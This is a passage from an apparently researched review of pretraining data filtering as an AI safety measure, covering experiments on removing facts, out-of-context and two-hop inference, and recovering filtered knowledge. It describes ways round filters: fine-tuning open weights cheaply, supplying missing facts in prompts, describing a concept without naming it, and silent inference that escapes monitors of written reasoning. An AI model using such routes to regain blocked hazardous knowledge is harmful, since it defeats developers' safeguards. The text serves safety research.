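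*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) and ∇*L*(*q*) are the gradients of the model's loss on the training sentence and on the test sentence. The score is high if learning to predict *z* also helps the model predict *q*. *H* describes how the total training loss curves around the model's final weights, and its inverse corrects for directions in which the loss changes quickly or slowly. *H* is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers use approximations. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three, and K-FAC gave the most consistent results.

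They used facts that the full model had learned and the filtered model hadn't, so they already knew that the deleted sentences mattered. For the Wikipedia model, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest K-FAC scores for each fact. Only 19% of these contained both of the fact's entities, and 66% contained only one. Others contained the relation without the right entities, such as a sentence about Germany's capital when the fact was about France's.

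Each sentence that mentions both entities seems to matter more than each sentence that mentions only one, even though the latter hold 66% of the top places. Sentences with one entity are far more common, so they would fill many of the top places even if each were less likely to matter. If a fact has 100 co-occurrences among 5 million sentences, they make up 0.002% of the text, far less than their 19% share of the top places.

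Some of the high scores also look like errors. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a step in their method that gives short texts extra weight. Influence functions rely on assumptions that usually don't hold for language models, for instance that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would lower the loss. Retraining is the more reliable test, although it can't show which individual sentences were responsible.

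Despite these doubts, the scores fit the OLMo 2 results, where the model stopped learning the facts only after the researchers also removed documents with a single name. Such documents could help a model guess the common answers, or give it related facts from which to infer the target. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Neither experiment tests whether the models combined facts from different documents, which would require training text designed for that purpose.

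Chen and colleagues suggested influence-based filters. If the scores for harmful relationships look like these, a filter that deleted the highest-scoring sentences would mostly delete text that names only one of the two concepts, so it would over-block in the same way as the stricter co-occurrence rule.

### Why grammar was easier to remove

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on grammar. English speakers say "I'm not playing anymore" but usually not "I'm playing anymore", because words like "anymore" normally need a negation nearby. The researchers deleted the sentences that followed this pattern, trained a new model, and tested whether it could pick the correct sentence in each of 100 pairs. Accuracy in the largest model fell from 86% to 54% (guessing would give 50%). In a similar test on word order in questions, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 44.5%.

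The filter removed 32 of the 36 points of accuracy above chance for "anymore" and similar words, or 89%. By the same measure, the net loss for the facts was about 20% in Common Corpus and 16% in Wikipedia. The comparison is loose, since the grammar test has only two options and the facts test has dozens, but the difference is very large.

This is probably because the researchers chose patterns that depend on a few particular words or on rare types of sentence. A program that analyses sentence structure can find nearly every sentence containing these patterns. A fact can be stated in far more ways, and the names in it also appear in much other text. Only one grammatical pattern survived filtering in the larger models, the one in sentences such as "There are few cars". Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples, and note that this pattern is easy to learn anyway.

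Grammar can also be hard to remove. In an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, models learned to accept phrases like "a beautiful five days" from related phrases, although the training text contained no examples of the construction itself. How well a filter works may therefore depend more on how much related text remains than on whether it targets facts or grammar. A relationship that only a few specialists describe, always in the same terms, might be easier to remove because little related text would remain.

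### Replacing every name

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) took a much broader approach in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, aiming for models that rely on documents the user supplies instead of on remembered facts. Before training, they used a program to replace the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders. "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" might become "PLACE1 is the capital of PLACE2". A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but gets a new one in the next, so the model can follow each text without connecting its entities to those in other documents.

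The anonymised models had between 135 million and 3 billion parameters, and each was trained alongside a normal model of the same size. Without any supporting text, the largest normal model answered 40.3% of questions correctly on LAMA, a test of simple facts, and the matching anonymised model answered 3.8%. On a second test, SQuAD, the scores were 39.7% and 1.9%. The anonymised models were slightly better than the normal ones at answering questions about a text they were given.

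The test almost guarantees a result that looks like nearly complete removal, because Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the questions. "What is the capital of Poland?" reaches the model as a question about an unnamed place, which nobody could answer. The scores show only that the whole system, including the program that hides the names, doesn't reveal facts. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch that program off, and the test didn't measure what the model would answer then.

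Some knowledge could have got through, because the program missed about 13% of the names in a sample of 50 documents. Cohen and colleagues argue that the missed names are mostly rare ones, which carry little of the total knowledge. Missing rare names would matter more for a safety filter, since a hazardous relationship is more likely to involve a rare name than a famous one. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that a description can identify someone without a name, for example by giving a president's number and birthplace.

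Anonymisation suits a developer who wants to remove facts about named things in general. It can't remove one relationship and keep related ones, since it also hides that Warsaw is the largest city in Poland and that Chopin was a composer. It doesn't hide numbers or ordinary nouns, so relationships between them, which make up much technical knowledge, stay in the text.

### From capitals to technical know-how

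Most of these experiments used facts about named entities, which are easy to search for, but technical relationships often connect ordinary words. Suppose the target is (salt, raises the boiling point of, water). A filter that deleted every passage mentioning both salt and water would remove many recipes, and it would miss passages that express the relationship with "brine" or "the dissolved solid". Filtering by co-occurrence would probably have lower precision and recall here than it does for capitals.

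Nadkarni and colleagues tested a closer case, using exam questions, many of them about science. These questions often contain no names to search for, so the researchers used BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the distinctive words they share with a query. For each question the model had just learned to answer, they replaced the 1,000 best-matching documents in the latest stretch of training. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

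| Test | Questions | Documents replaced | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, after replacement | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77 | 10.0% | 84.8% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| SciQ | 353 | 21.3% | 80.6% | 50.6% | 25.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 50 | 6.6% | 78.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

The model kept a substantial part of its accuracy on all three tests, even though the researchers had replaced up to a fifth of the documents. In exploratory runs, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made little difference. Part of the problem was that the search also matched many documents that were only on the same topic as the question. In samples rated by GPT-5, between 10% and 61% of the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method. As before, the model had also trained on earlier, unaltered documents.

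Technical knowledge may also be harder to remove because it can follow from more general knowledge. A model that has learned general chemistry, for example, may be able to work out how salt affects boiling water. By contrast, a capital is fairly arbitrary, since nothing in general geography implies that Poland is governed from Warsaw and not from Kraków.

Rarity has the opposite effect. Oji and colleagues chose facts that appeared often enough in the Persian text for their removal to matter, and Sindlinger and colleagues required at least ten co-occurrences. For an obscure technical relationship, a filter would have fewer passages to remove, and the model would have less other text from which to learn about the concepts involved. Rarely mentioned subjects transferred weakly from English to Persian, which supports this, at least for names.

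The models in these experiments were also small or only partly trained. The largest had 7 billion parameters and had trained for about 3,000 steps. A larger model can learn a fact from fewer passages and may be better at inferring what is missing, so more facts might survive filtering. Rathi and Radford found that topic filters became more effective as models grew, but they measured how well models predicted medical text in general, not whether particular facts survived.

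These experiments are therefore good evidence that deleting co-occurrences doesn't reliably remove a fact, since it failed even on simple facts and small models, but they can't be used to estimate well how many technical relationships would survive in a large model. A developer could estimate this by adding a few hundred harmless technical relationships, about as rare and specialised as the real targets, to the list of what it filters out of an actual training run. It could then question the finished model about them and publish the results without revealing anything dangerous.

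## What a model can infer from the text that remains

The filtering experiments on capitals and birthplaces couldn't show whether the models had combined statements from different documents. To test this, researchers write training text in which no single document states the answer, then ask the trained model for the answer without including any of that text in the prompt. A model that answers correctly has drawn a conclusion from facts it learned in training, which is called out-of-context reasoning.

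Researchers distinguish three forms of inference. In deduction, the model chains facts together. If one page says that Anna Nowak was born in Gdańsk and another says that Gdańsk is in Poland, the model can conclude that she was born in Poland. In induction, it infers a hidden fact from many observations, such as a city's location from its distances to other cities. In abduction, it infers the best explanation for the facts in the text. For example, a model that has learned that countries usually put their embassies in capitals might infer from mentions of several embassies in Warsaw that Warsaw is a capital. Unlike the conclusion about Anna Nowak, this inference could be wrong even if every page is right.

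### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Connecting the Dots* that a developer might delete every passage that states a hazardous fact from the training data and still leave implicit evidence for it scattered across many documents. They used harmless puzzles to test whether a model could piece such evidence together.

In the best-known puzzle, the researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances from each coded city to 500 known ones. One example gave the distance from Santiago to City 50337 as 11,800 kilometres. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded one, so that a close neighbour wouldn't reveal the answer, and each distance included a random error of up to 200 kilometres. The paper's abstract mentions only distances,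 but the training examples also included compass directions, such as that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa.

A single distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known one. A second circle crosses it at two points, and a third usually shows which point is right. When the distances contain errors, more of them narrow down the position. If the typical error is σ and the known cities lie in all directions, *n* distances locate the hidden city to within roughly

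σ × √(2/*n*)

north to south, and the same east to west. Here σ is about 120 kilometres, including rounding, so 500 distances give about 8 kilometres and even ten give about 54. No single document identifies Paris, but a small fraction of them together would be enough for a careful reader.

When the researchers asked which city a code stood for, GPT-3.5 named the right one 56% of the time on average, although it had seen no examples of that question in fine-tuning. They also asked it to pick a common local food from five options, four of them from neighbouring countries, and it gave the right one a probability of 57%. To answer this question, the model has to infer the country from the code and then the food from the country.

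The researchers set four other puzzles of the same kind. They tested GPT-4 on all but the one with named functions, and it did better overall than GPT-3.5 on each. The table gives results for GPT-3.5.

| Puzzle | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city it is | Named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but above the baseline |
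| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a named function | The formula | About 65% for *x* − 1, but no success for *x* + 5 |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions they are | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

The coins show how a model can pick up evidence that it can't report well. Half of the models trained on coins with a 70% bias, and half on coins with an 80% bias. When asked which bias it was, all of them preferred 80%, but those that had seen 80% preferred it more strongly. The researchers could use the strength of this preference to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, though a user who only asked the question would have learned much less.

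When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 guessed Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues chose famous cities for this reason, so the 56% comes from favourable cases. A hazardous fact may be more like Ankara, and the model could guess a similar but better-known fact instead. When the hidden function was *x* + 5, GPT-3.5 often answered *x* + 2 or *x* + 3, so it recognised the addition but got the number wrong. An answer with the wrong number would be useless in many technical procedures.

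The training also helped the model considerably. Every example came with an instruction saying that a company had encoded real cities with ID numbers. Each city had 5,045 examples, all using the same code name, and the fine-tuning data contained only the puzzle. In a pretraining corpus, the clues would be scattered among trillions of tokens and might share no label. GPT-3.5 did poorly on the mixture of functions, which also had no label. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that mattered for safety. But they also noted that the variety of pretraining data might help a model connect clues as well as make them harder to find.

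### Fictitious chatbots

Earlier results on chaining facts were much weaker. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on text describing the habits of seven invented chatbots. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its international calling code. The text gave no examples of the chatbots behaving this way. The researchers then asked the models to respond as a particular chatbot.

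With 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model got at most 6% of the responses right, barely above the 2% it got without fine-tuning. With 300 differently worded versions, it reached 17%. In a harder test, one set of documents said that a company called Latent had made Pangolin, another said that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model, LLaMA-13B, averaged 9%, although the GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with a certain prompt.

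The order in which a text states a fact also mattered. Fine-tuning a model on a sentence saying that Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville did not make it more likely to give his name when asked who the mayor was. A model could therefore fail to connect a series of facts because the corpus states one of them only in the wrong order. But a large corpus probably states a common fact in both orders and in many wordings.

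In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) used two of these chatbots and a new one to test inference to the best explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of all three. They then put sample replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when the prompt contained no replies.

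GPT-4o failed with the other two. One of them, Albatross, gives wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. The other, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels, and GPT-4o was less likely to name Axolotl when given its replies. The results for GPT-4o mini showed no evidence of abduction with any of the three. German is also very easy to recognise, so the one success required little interpretation of the evidence.

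In a second experiment, the researchers also put the replies into the training data. They trained GPT-4o in seven rounds, each on text with more words beginning with vowels than the last. A model that had first read the description of Axolotl reached an average of 50% such words after four rounds, whereas a model that had not read it took all seven. For a while the first model also called itself Axolotl more often than at the start, but by the sixth round it did so less often. This result is suggestive, but the researchers tested only one habit.

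Abduction would be a particular problem for a filter if models could do it reliably. Imran and colleagues point out that deduction needs a keyword in the question that also appears in the relevant training text, while abduction needs only signs of the thing itself. A user could then describe some observations without knowing what to call their cause, and the model could name it. Evidence that models can do this without written reasoning is still limited.

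### Two separately learned facts

Research since then has concentrated on chains of two facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats each relation as a function that takes one entity to another. A chain of two relations is then

*r*₂(*r*₁(*e*₁)) = *e*₃

The entity in the middle, *e*₂ = *r*₁(*e*₁), is called the bridge. Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of asking which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The bridge is 86 and the answer is radon.

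A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the bridge. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" without working out the year, because her name often appears near that country's or because the United States is a common answer. They therefore exclude questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training.

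Other researchers avoid shortcuts by inventing the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes tests in which Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o learned fictional facts in fine-tuning. The models could answer two-step questions about these facts when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they failed if both facts were invented but could succeed if one was a real fact from pretraining.

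Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small model from scratch on made-up entities and relations. It learned every individual fact but practised two-step questions on only some of them. They then tested it on new two-step questions that mixed practised and unpractised facts.

| First fact | Second fact | Result without written reasoning |
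|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Clear gains, but later in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

The model could therefore chain two facts only if it had already used the second fact as the second step of another question. Its internal activity suggests why. Text passes through the model's eight layers in order, and the model has usually identified the bridge by the fifth, so the remaining layers have to retrieve the second fact. But when the model learned that fact in isolation, the lower layers retrieved it, and the upper layers learned only to pass on the answer.

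Two changes each greatly improved the results on unpractised facts without giving the model any new two-step questions about them. In one, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on those facts, presented as internal activity instead of words. In the other, the top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four, and the model's output went through them a second time.

In a very large corpus, well-known facts probably appear often as the second step of an inference. An obscure fact might never appear that way, which would make it harder for a model to combine with another fact without writing out the steps. This could also explain why one real fact was enough to help the larger models, if that fact was the second step.

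Models have become better at combining facts without writing out the steps, at least with facts they already know. Greenblatt built a new set of questions to test this for a January 2026 post on the Redwood Research blog, and required models to answer immediately.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so the ability doesn't improve with every release. But models newer than these may well do better. The scores can't be compared directly with Berglund and colleagues' 9%, because their models had to learn invented facts and then act on them.

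### Writing the first fact down

A model that can't combine two facts without writing anything down may be able to do so if it writes the first one down. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the country where Anna Nowak was born. If the model writes "Anna Nowak was born in Poland", the word "Poland" becomes part of the text it reads next. It then only has to answer an ordinary question about Poland's capital, starting from its lowest layer, where it normally looks up such facts. This can work even if the model has never used the capital as a second step. The second pass in Zhang and colleagues' altered model probably helps for much the same reason.

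If a model recalls each fact with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it correctly writes out a chain of *k* facts with probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.95, that is about 90% for two facts and 86% for three. A model could therefore answer most questions that combine two or three facts when it writes out the steps, even if it fails most of them when it has to answer directly.

The difference between silent and written reasoning may not last. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports a training method for intermediate reasoning that was faster than ordinary written reasoning and performed about as well on two-step questions, even when the facts came from fine-tuning. Developers who adopt such methods for speed may also make it easier for models to infer blocked facts.

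A developer should therefore let a filtered model reason in writing before concluding that it can't infer something. In their test without answer options, O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models no chance to write down an intermediate fact before answering. Those models were small and had no training as assistants, so they probably couldn't have reasoned well in writing. But the same test could miss much of what a large reasoning model can infer.

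Written reasoning has one safety advantage, because people can read it. Treutlein and colleagues worry about silent inference because it lets a model acquire and use knowledge that appears nowhere in its training text or its reasoning. A company that runs its own model could monitor its written reasoning for such inferences, but it can't do that for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### From puzzles to technical procedures

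Barez and colleagues make a much stronger claim than any of these experiments can support. They argue that a model may rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless knowledge it kept, even after unlearning has removed that ability. For example, it might reconstruct a software attack from basic programming concepts. They also suggest that a model that has lost one way to reach a harmful result may find another.

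The puzzles support the first part of this argument. Deleting every statement of a fact doesn't guarantee that a model lacks it, because models can chain known facts and sometimes infer hidden ones. But a long technical procedure differs from the puzzles in several ways.

A long procedure may require dozens of facts. If a model recalls each one with 95% probability, it gets 20 in a row right about 36% of the time and 50 in a row about 8% of the time. With 99%, these figures rise to 82% and 61%. The actual rates may be higher if the model can check its work, or lower if it repeats the same misunderstanding. Small improvements in reliability therefore matter a lot for long procedures, and a result on two facts is weak evidence of how a model will perform on them.

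The model also has to find the relevant facts. A two-step question, such as one involving Tesla's age and an atomic number, indicates which facts to look up. When someone asks how to achieve a result, the model has to pick a few useful facts from the millions it has learned. None of these experiments measures how well it can do that.

When an unlearned model regains an ability, it may have recovered knowledge that the unlearning suppressed, whereas a filtered model would have to infer that knowledge if the filter caught every passage. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* didn't appear to do this. They scored near chance on WMDP's biology questions without answer options, despite keeping much of their general biology. This is evidence that small models can't easily infer the missing knowledge when they answer immediately. However, the filter had also removed many of the facts from which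 they might have inferred the answers.

Some practical know-how may not follow from facts. A recipe can give the flour, water, temperature and time for a loaf of bread, but a baker also knows from experience how the dough should feel when it is ready. Perhaps nobody has written that down, or the description helps only someone who has handled dough. Barez and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge, which they describe as localised facts and patterns, and capabilities, which emerge from many pieces of knowledge working together.

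In the chatbot experiments, even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they were poor at acting on them. Answering in German isn't a new skill for a language model, so Berglund and colleagues expect unfamiliar tasks to be harder.

This gap partly helps filtering. If a procedure depends on tricks that people discover only by trial and error, a model can't deduce them from textbook facts, so deleting the passages that describe them may work well. But a model might learn similar tricks from harmless text about a related subject, as a baker might learn about bread from making pizza, and a list of triples would hardly capture such know-how. These experiments don't show that models can rebuild long dangerous procedures from harmless knowledge, though the claim is plausible and becomes more so as models reason better.

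### Protecting a filter against inference

A developer can break a chain of two facts by deleting either one, but hiding a fact that follows from many observations can require deleting far more text. In the coin puzzle, even a perfect reader needs at least 122 flips to tell a bias of 70% from one of 80% with 90% reliability. The training data had 1,500 examples per coin, so a filter would have to delete about 92% of them to keep a perfect reader below that level. For the hidden cities, deleting 98% of the distances would still leave ten, enough to locate a city to within about 54 kilometres in each direction. GPT-3.5 was far from a perfect reader, and did no better than its baseline when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and allowed no written reasoning. A developer could therefore leave more evidence in the corpus for a weak model, but the facts would stay hidden only because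 the model is bad at inferring them.

Deleting the whole subject removes facts that nobody thought to list, but it also removes more of what the model would learn about neighbouring science. Barez and colleagues add that it can reduce safety, because a model that knows little about security flaws may be unable to recognise and avoid them. A developer who wants the model to write secure software would have to weigh that loss against the protection that deletion provides.

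A developer could instead keep the supporting facts but vary their wording less across the corpus. Berglund and colleagues saw no significant out-of-context reasoning when every copy of a description was identical, but it appeared when only 10% of the examples were paraphrases, so this protection would be fragile. It would also make the model worse at using those facts for legitimate purposes. Avoiding designs that improve silent reasoning would do little, because the model could still reason in writing.

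A developer gives up much less by testing for inference than by deleting large parts of the corpus. If the developer filters out some harmless relationships as a trial, some of them should follow from facts left in the corpus. The developer should then ask the trained model about these relationships, both with and without written reasoning before it answers. Some questions should describe the subject without naming it, to test for abduction. If the model infers many of these relationships, it can probably infer some of the dangerous ones too.

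The developer would learn this only after paying for the training run. Testing a smaller model first would be cheaper but could be falsely reassuring. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the puzzles, larger GPT-3 and LLaMA models did better than smaller ones on the chatbots, and GPT-4o recognised Pangolin but GPT-4o mini didn't. If a small model makes the forbidden inferences, the developer should expect a larger one to make them too, but if the small model doesn't make them, that is only weak evidence that the larger one won't.

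## Knowledge supplied after pretraining

A filter controls only what a model learns in pretraining. Later, a user or a search tool can put the missing relationship into the prompt, and someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on text that states it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted long fine-tuning but readily used scientific abstracts supplied in the prompt.

### Text in the prompt

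If a filter has removed the fact (Warsaw, capital of, Poland) from the training data, a user can still write "Warsaw is Poland's capital" in the prompt and ask for a two-day tour of the national government buildings. The model can then plan the tour as if the fact had been in its training data. The filter has still worked if the developer wanted to keep the model from revealing the capital, since the user already knew it, but it has made little difference if the developer wanted to prevent help with the tour.

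The user may not even have to state the relationship. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still has the concepts of "cat", "big" and "striped", the last two partly because it needs them for zebras. A user can therefore describe a big, striped cat and ask questions about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove size and stripes too, which would make the model worse at answering questions about zebras.

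This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it applies to filters as much as to unlearning, because unlearning can at best match a model that never saw the unwanted text, which is what a perfect filter produces.

The closure of a set of facts, introduced earlier for choosing which relationships to block, also describes this problem. Let *K* be the facts the model learned, *C* the facts in the prompt, and *R* the inferences the model can reliably draw. The model can reach the target *k* if

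*k* ∈ Ω(*K* ∪ *C*, *R*)

A filter makes *K* smaller, but the user chooses *C*, and *R* grows as models reason better. The larger *R* is, the less the user has to supply. Suppose the model has read the eighteenth-century diary that gives the distance to Kraków in "old miles". Once a historian has worked out how long an old mile was, a user can put that one fact in the prompt and get the distance in kilometres. If the model couldn't connect the two facts, the user would have to supply the distance in kilometres.

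Until now, models have reasoned too poorly to infer some filtered facts from clues. In the experiments with hidden cities, GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline when the clues were in its prompt and it had to answer immediately. Newer models can write out their reasoning and read far more at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, can read several books at once because it accepts a million tokens, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

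*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, Kyle O'Brien, warned in autumn 2026 that filtering alone won't make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune a model or put the missing material in the prompt. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable. He believes a robust solution would have to prevent a model both from learning the target knowledge and from reasoning about it in the prompt, and nobody yet knows how to do that. He also worries that his work made filtering look better than it is.

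Preventing a model from reasoning about a subject can also hinder legitimate users. A doctor who pastes a paper into the prompt, for example, wants the model to understand it. Circuit breaking, which stopped the *Deep Ignorance* models from using the abstracts, would hinder that doctor as well as an attacker. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) studies how unlearning affects a model's ability to use removed knowledge when a user supplies it, a side effect that earlier work had largely overlooked.

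### What a model adds to a search tool

*Deep Ignorance* responds to the worry about search tools in a footnote. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can connect a model to a search tool could use the tool without the model, so the model is likely to give limited extra help.

The added risk is therefore the difference between two probabilities:

*U* = P(success with search and model) − P(success with search alone)

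If the model only retrieves and repeats text, *U* is close to 0. But the model may also choose the right pages from thousands, translate them, connect information from two of them, or carry out the steps they describe. Suppose the diary and a text giving the length of an old mile are in different archives, and both are in Polish. A contestant who doesn't read Polish might never find the answer by searching, but a model with the same search tool might find it in minutes.

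The computer security tests by Saebo and colleagues are consistent with this. The demonstrations of software flaws supplied missing knowledge, but the models turned that knowledge into attacks themselves. The tests had no human participants, so they don't show what a person could have done alone with the same demonstrations.

O'Brien now thinks he gave the footnote's argument too much weight because he was judging by the chatbots of summer 2025. He says he already knows how to code but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. This is one researcher's experience with legitimate work, so it is weak evidence about how much *U* has grown for dangerous tasks. But it is a good example of how AI can help people without supplying facts they lack.

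A developer could measure what a filter contributes by giving the same harmless but difficult task to three groups of people. The first group would have only a search tool, the second would also have a filtered model, and the third would have the search tool and an unfiltered model. The difference in performance between the second and third groups is the help that the filter removes, and the difference between the first and second is the help that remains. A benchmark such as WMDP can't measure the remaining help because the model has no search tool during the test.

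### Fine-tuning protein models

The fullest test of how the effects of filtering and fine-tuning change with model size comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in the string. The developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had already left much viral data out of training as a safeguard, but nobody had measured how well this exclusion resists fine-tuning at different model sizes.

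*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for five sizes of the ESM-2 model, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. It defines six filtering levels, each narrower than the one before.

| Level | Proteins in the set |
|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins, and close relatives from other organisms |
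| 1 | All viral proteins |
| 2 | Those from viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants |
| 3 | Those from viruses that infect humans |
| 4 | Those from viruses of particular concern |
| 5 | Those from influenza A |

Models were trained on data filtered at levels 0 to 3 (only 0 and 1 for the largest model), and the narrower sets were used only for testing. Level 0 removed 4.8% of the entries, and level 3 removed 0.11%.

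Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. It also made the larger models worse at a more practical task, ranking mutated versions of a viral protein by how well they work. The score for this task was how closely a model's ranking matched laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Filtering lowered the average score by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. Smaller models showed no significant drop.

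The effect grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's score on these proteins rose by 0.196, while the score of the model filtered at level 1 rose by 0.071. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. A filter's effect relative to an unfiltered model can therefore grow even as the filtered model gets better at the task the filter targets.

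The averages also hide how unevenly the filter affected different viral families. Retroviruses accounted for about 77% of the largest model's lost ability to predict viral proteins, probably in part because the unfiltered model was best at that family. A developer who reported only the average might assume the filter had worked about equally well on every family.

The results are fairly encouraging for narrow filters. At 650 million parameters, level 3 produced almost two thirds of the effect of level 0 while removing about a fortieth as much data. When a filter removed only some viral families, the model's ability on the others changed little, so these models didn't readily infer one family from another. But this doesn't show that a language model would have as much trouble inferring a missing fact, because a protein model can't reason in writing, and a family of viruses is still a topic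 rather than a relationship.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences the filter had removed. The table gives the compute each model size needed to match an unfiltered model on one large group of viral proteins, those from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. An exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Compute to catch up |
|---|---|
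| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs |

Even the last figure amounts to only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79. It is less than half a percent of the compute that trained the model, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

Recovering filtered knowledge takes more compute in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Part of the increase, however, arises because larger models use more compute per token, with or without the filter. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the 650-million-parameter one, and recovery took three to six times as much compute, so it may have needed no more text. The step from 150 million to 650 million parameters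 is better evidence of an effect from the filter, because the compute needed for recovery rose by a factor of 9 to 16, about two to four times what the extra compute per token explains.

It isn't safe to assume that recovering filtered knowledge always takes the same share of a language model's training compute. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their training tokens to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for proteins. If the share were always 0.4% of the training compute, an attacker would have to spend about $400,000 on a model that cost $100 million to train, which would stop most individuals but few governments.

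Some of the lost ability also came back without any viral data. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as released. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filter still made a difference. Even so, developers should test a filtered model after the kinds of harmless fine-tuning ordinary users are likely to do.

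These figures come from a single training run for each combination of size and filter, and from one model design that is relatively weak on viral proteins. The runs were also shorter than the original ESM-2 training, and the filter's effect was still growing when they ended. The costs exclude the work of finding the data, which is reasonable because most of the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues didn't test models that look up related proteins while they run, where they think filtering might be less effective. Their tests also don't measure anyone's ability to cause harm.

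### Suppression during pretraining

If fine-tuning can restore what a filter removed, a developer might try to make the model slower to learn that material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) tested one way to do this. Like Rathi and Radford, they treated medicine as the target and biology as the most closely related subject to keep.

To train a DETER model, researchers ranked educational web pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which held 20% of the tokens. They used the most medical quarter of the removed text as negative examples. Throughout pretraining, the model took one step of gradient ascent on this text after every 50 ordinary training steps, which made it worse at predicting medical writing. A model trained only on filtered data never sees this text.

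To test the result, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a medical database, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse each model was than the unfiltered model at predicting the right answers to test questions before fine-tuning.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge | Tokens to catch up |
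|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

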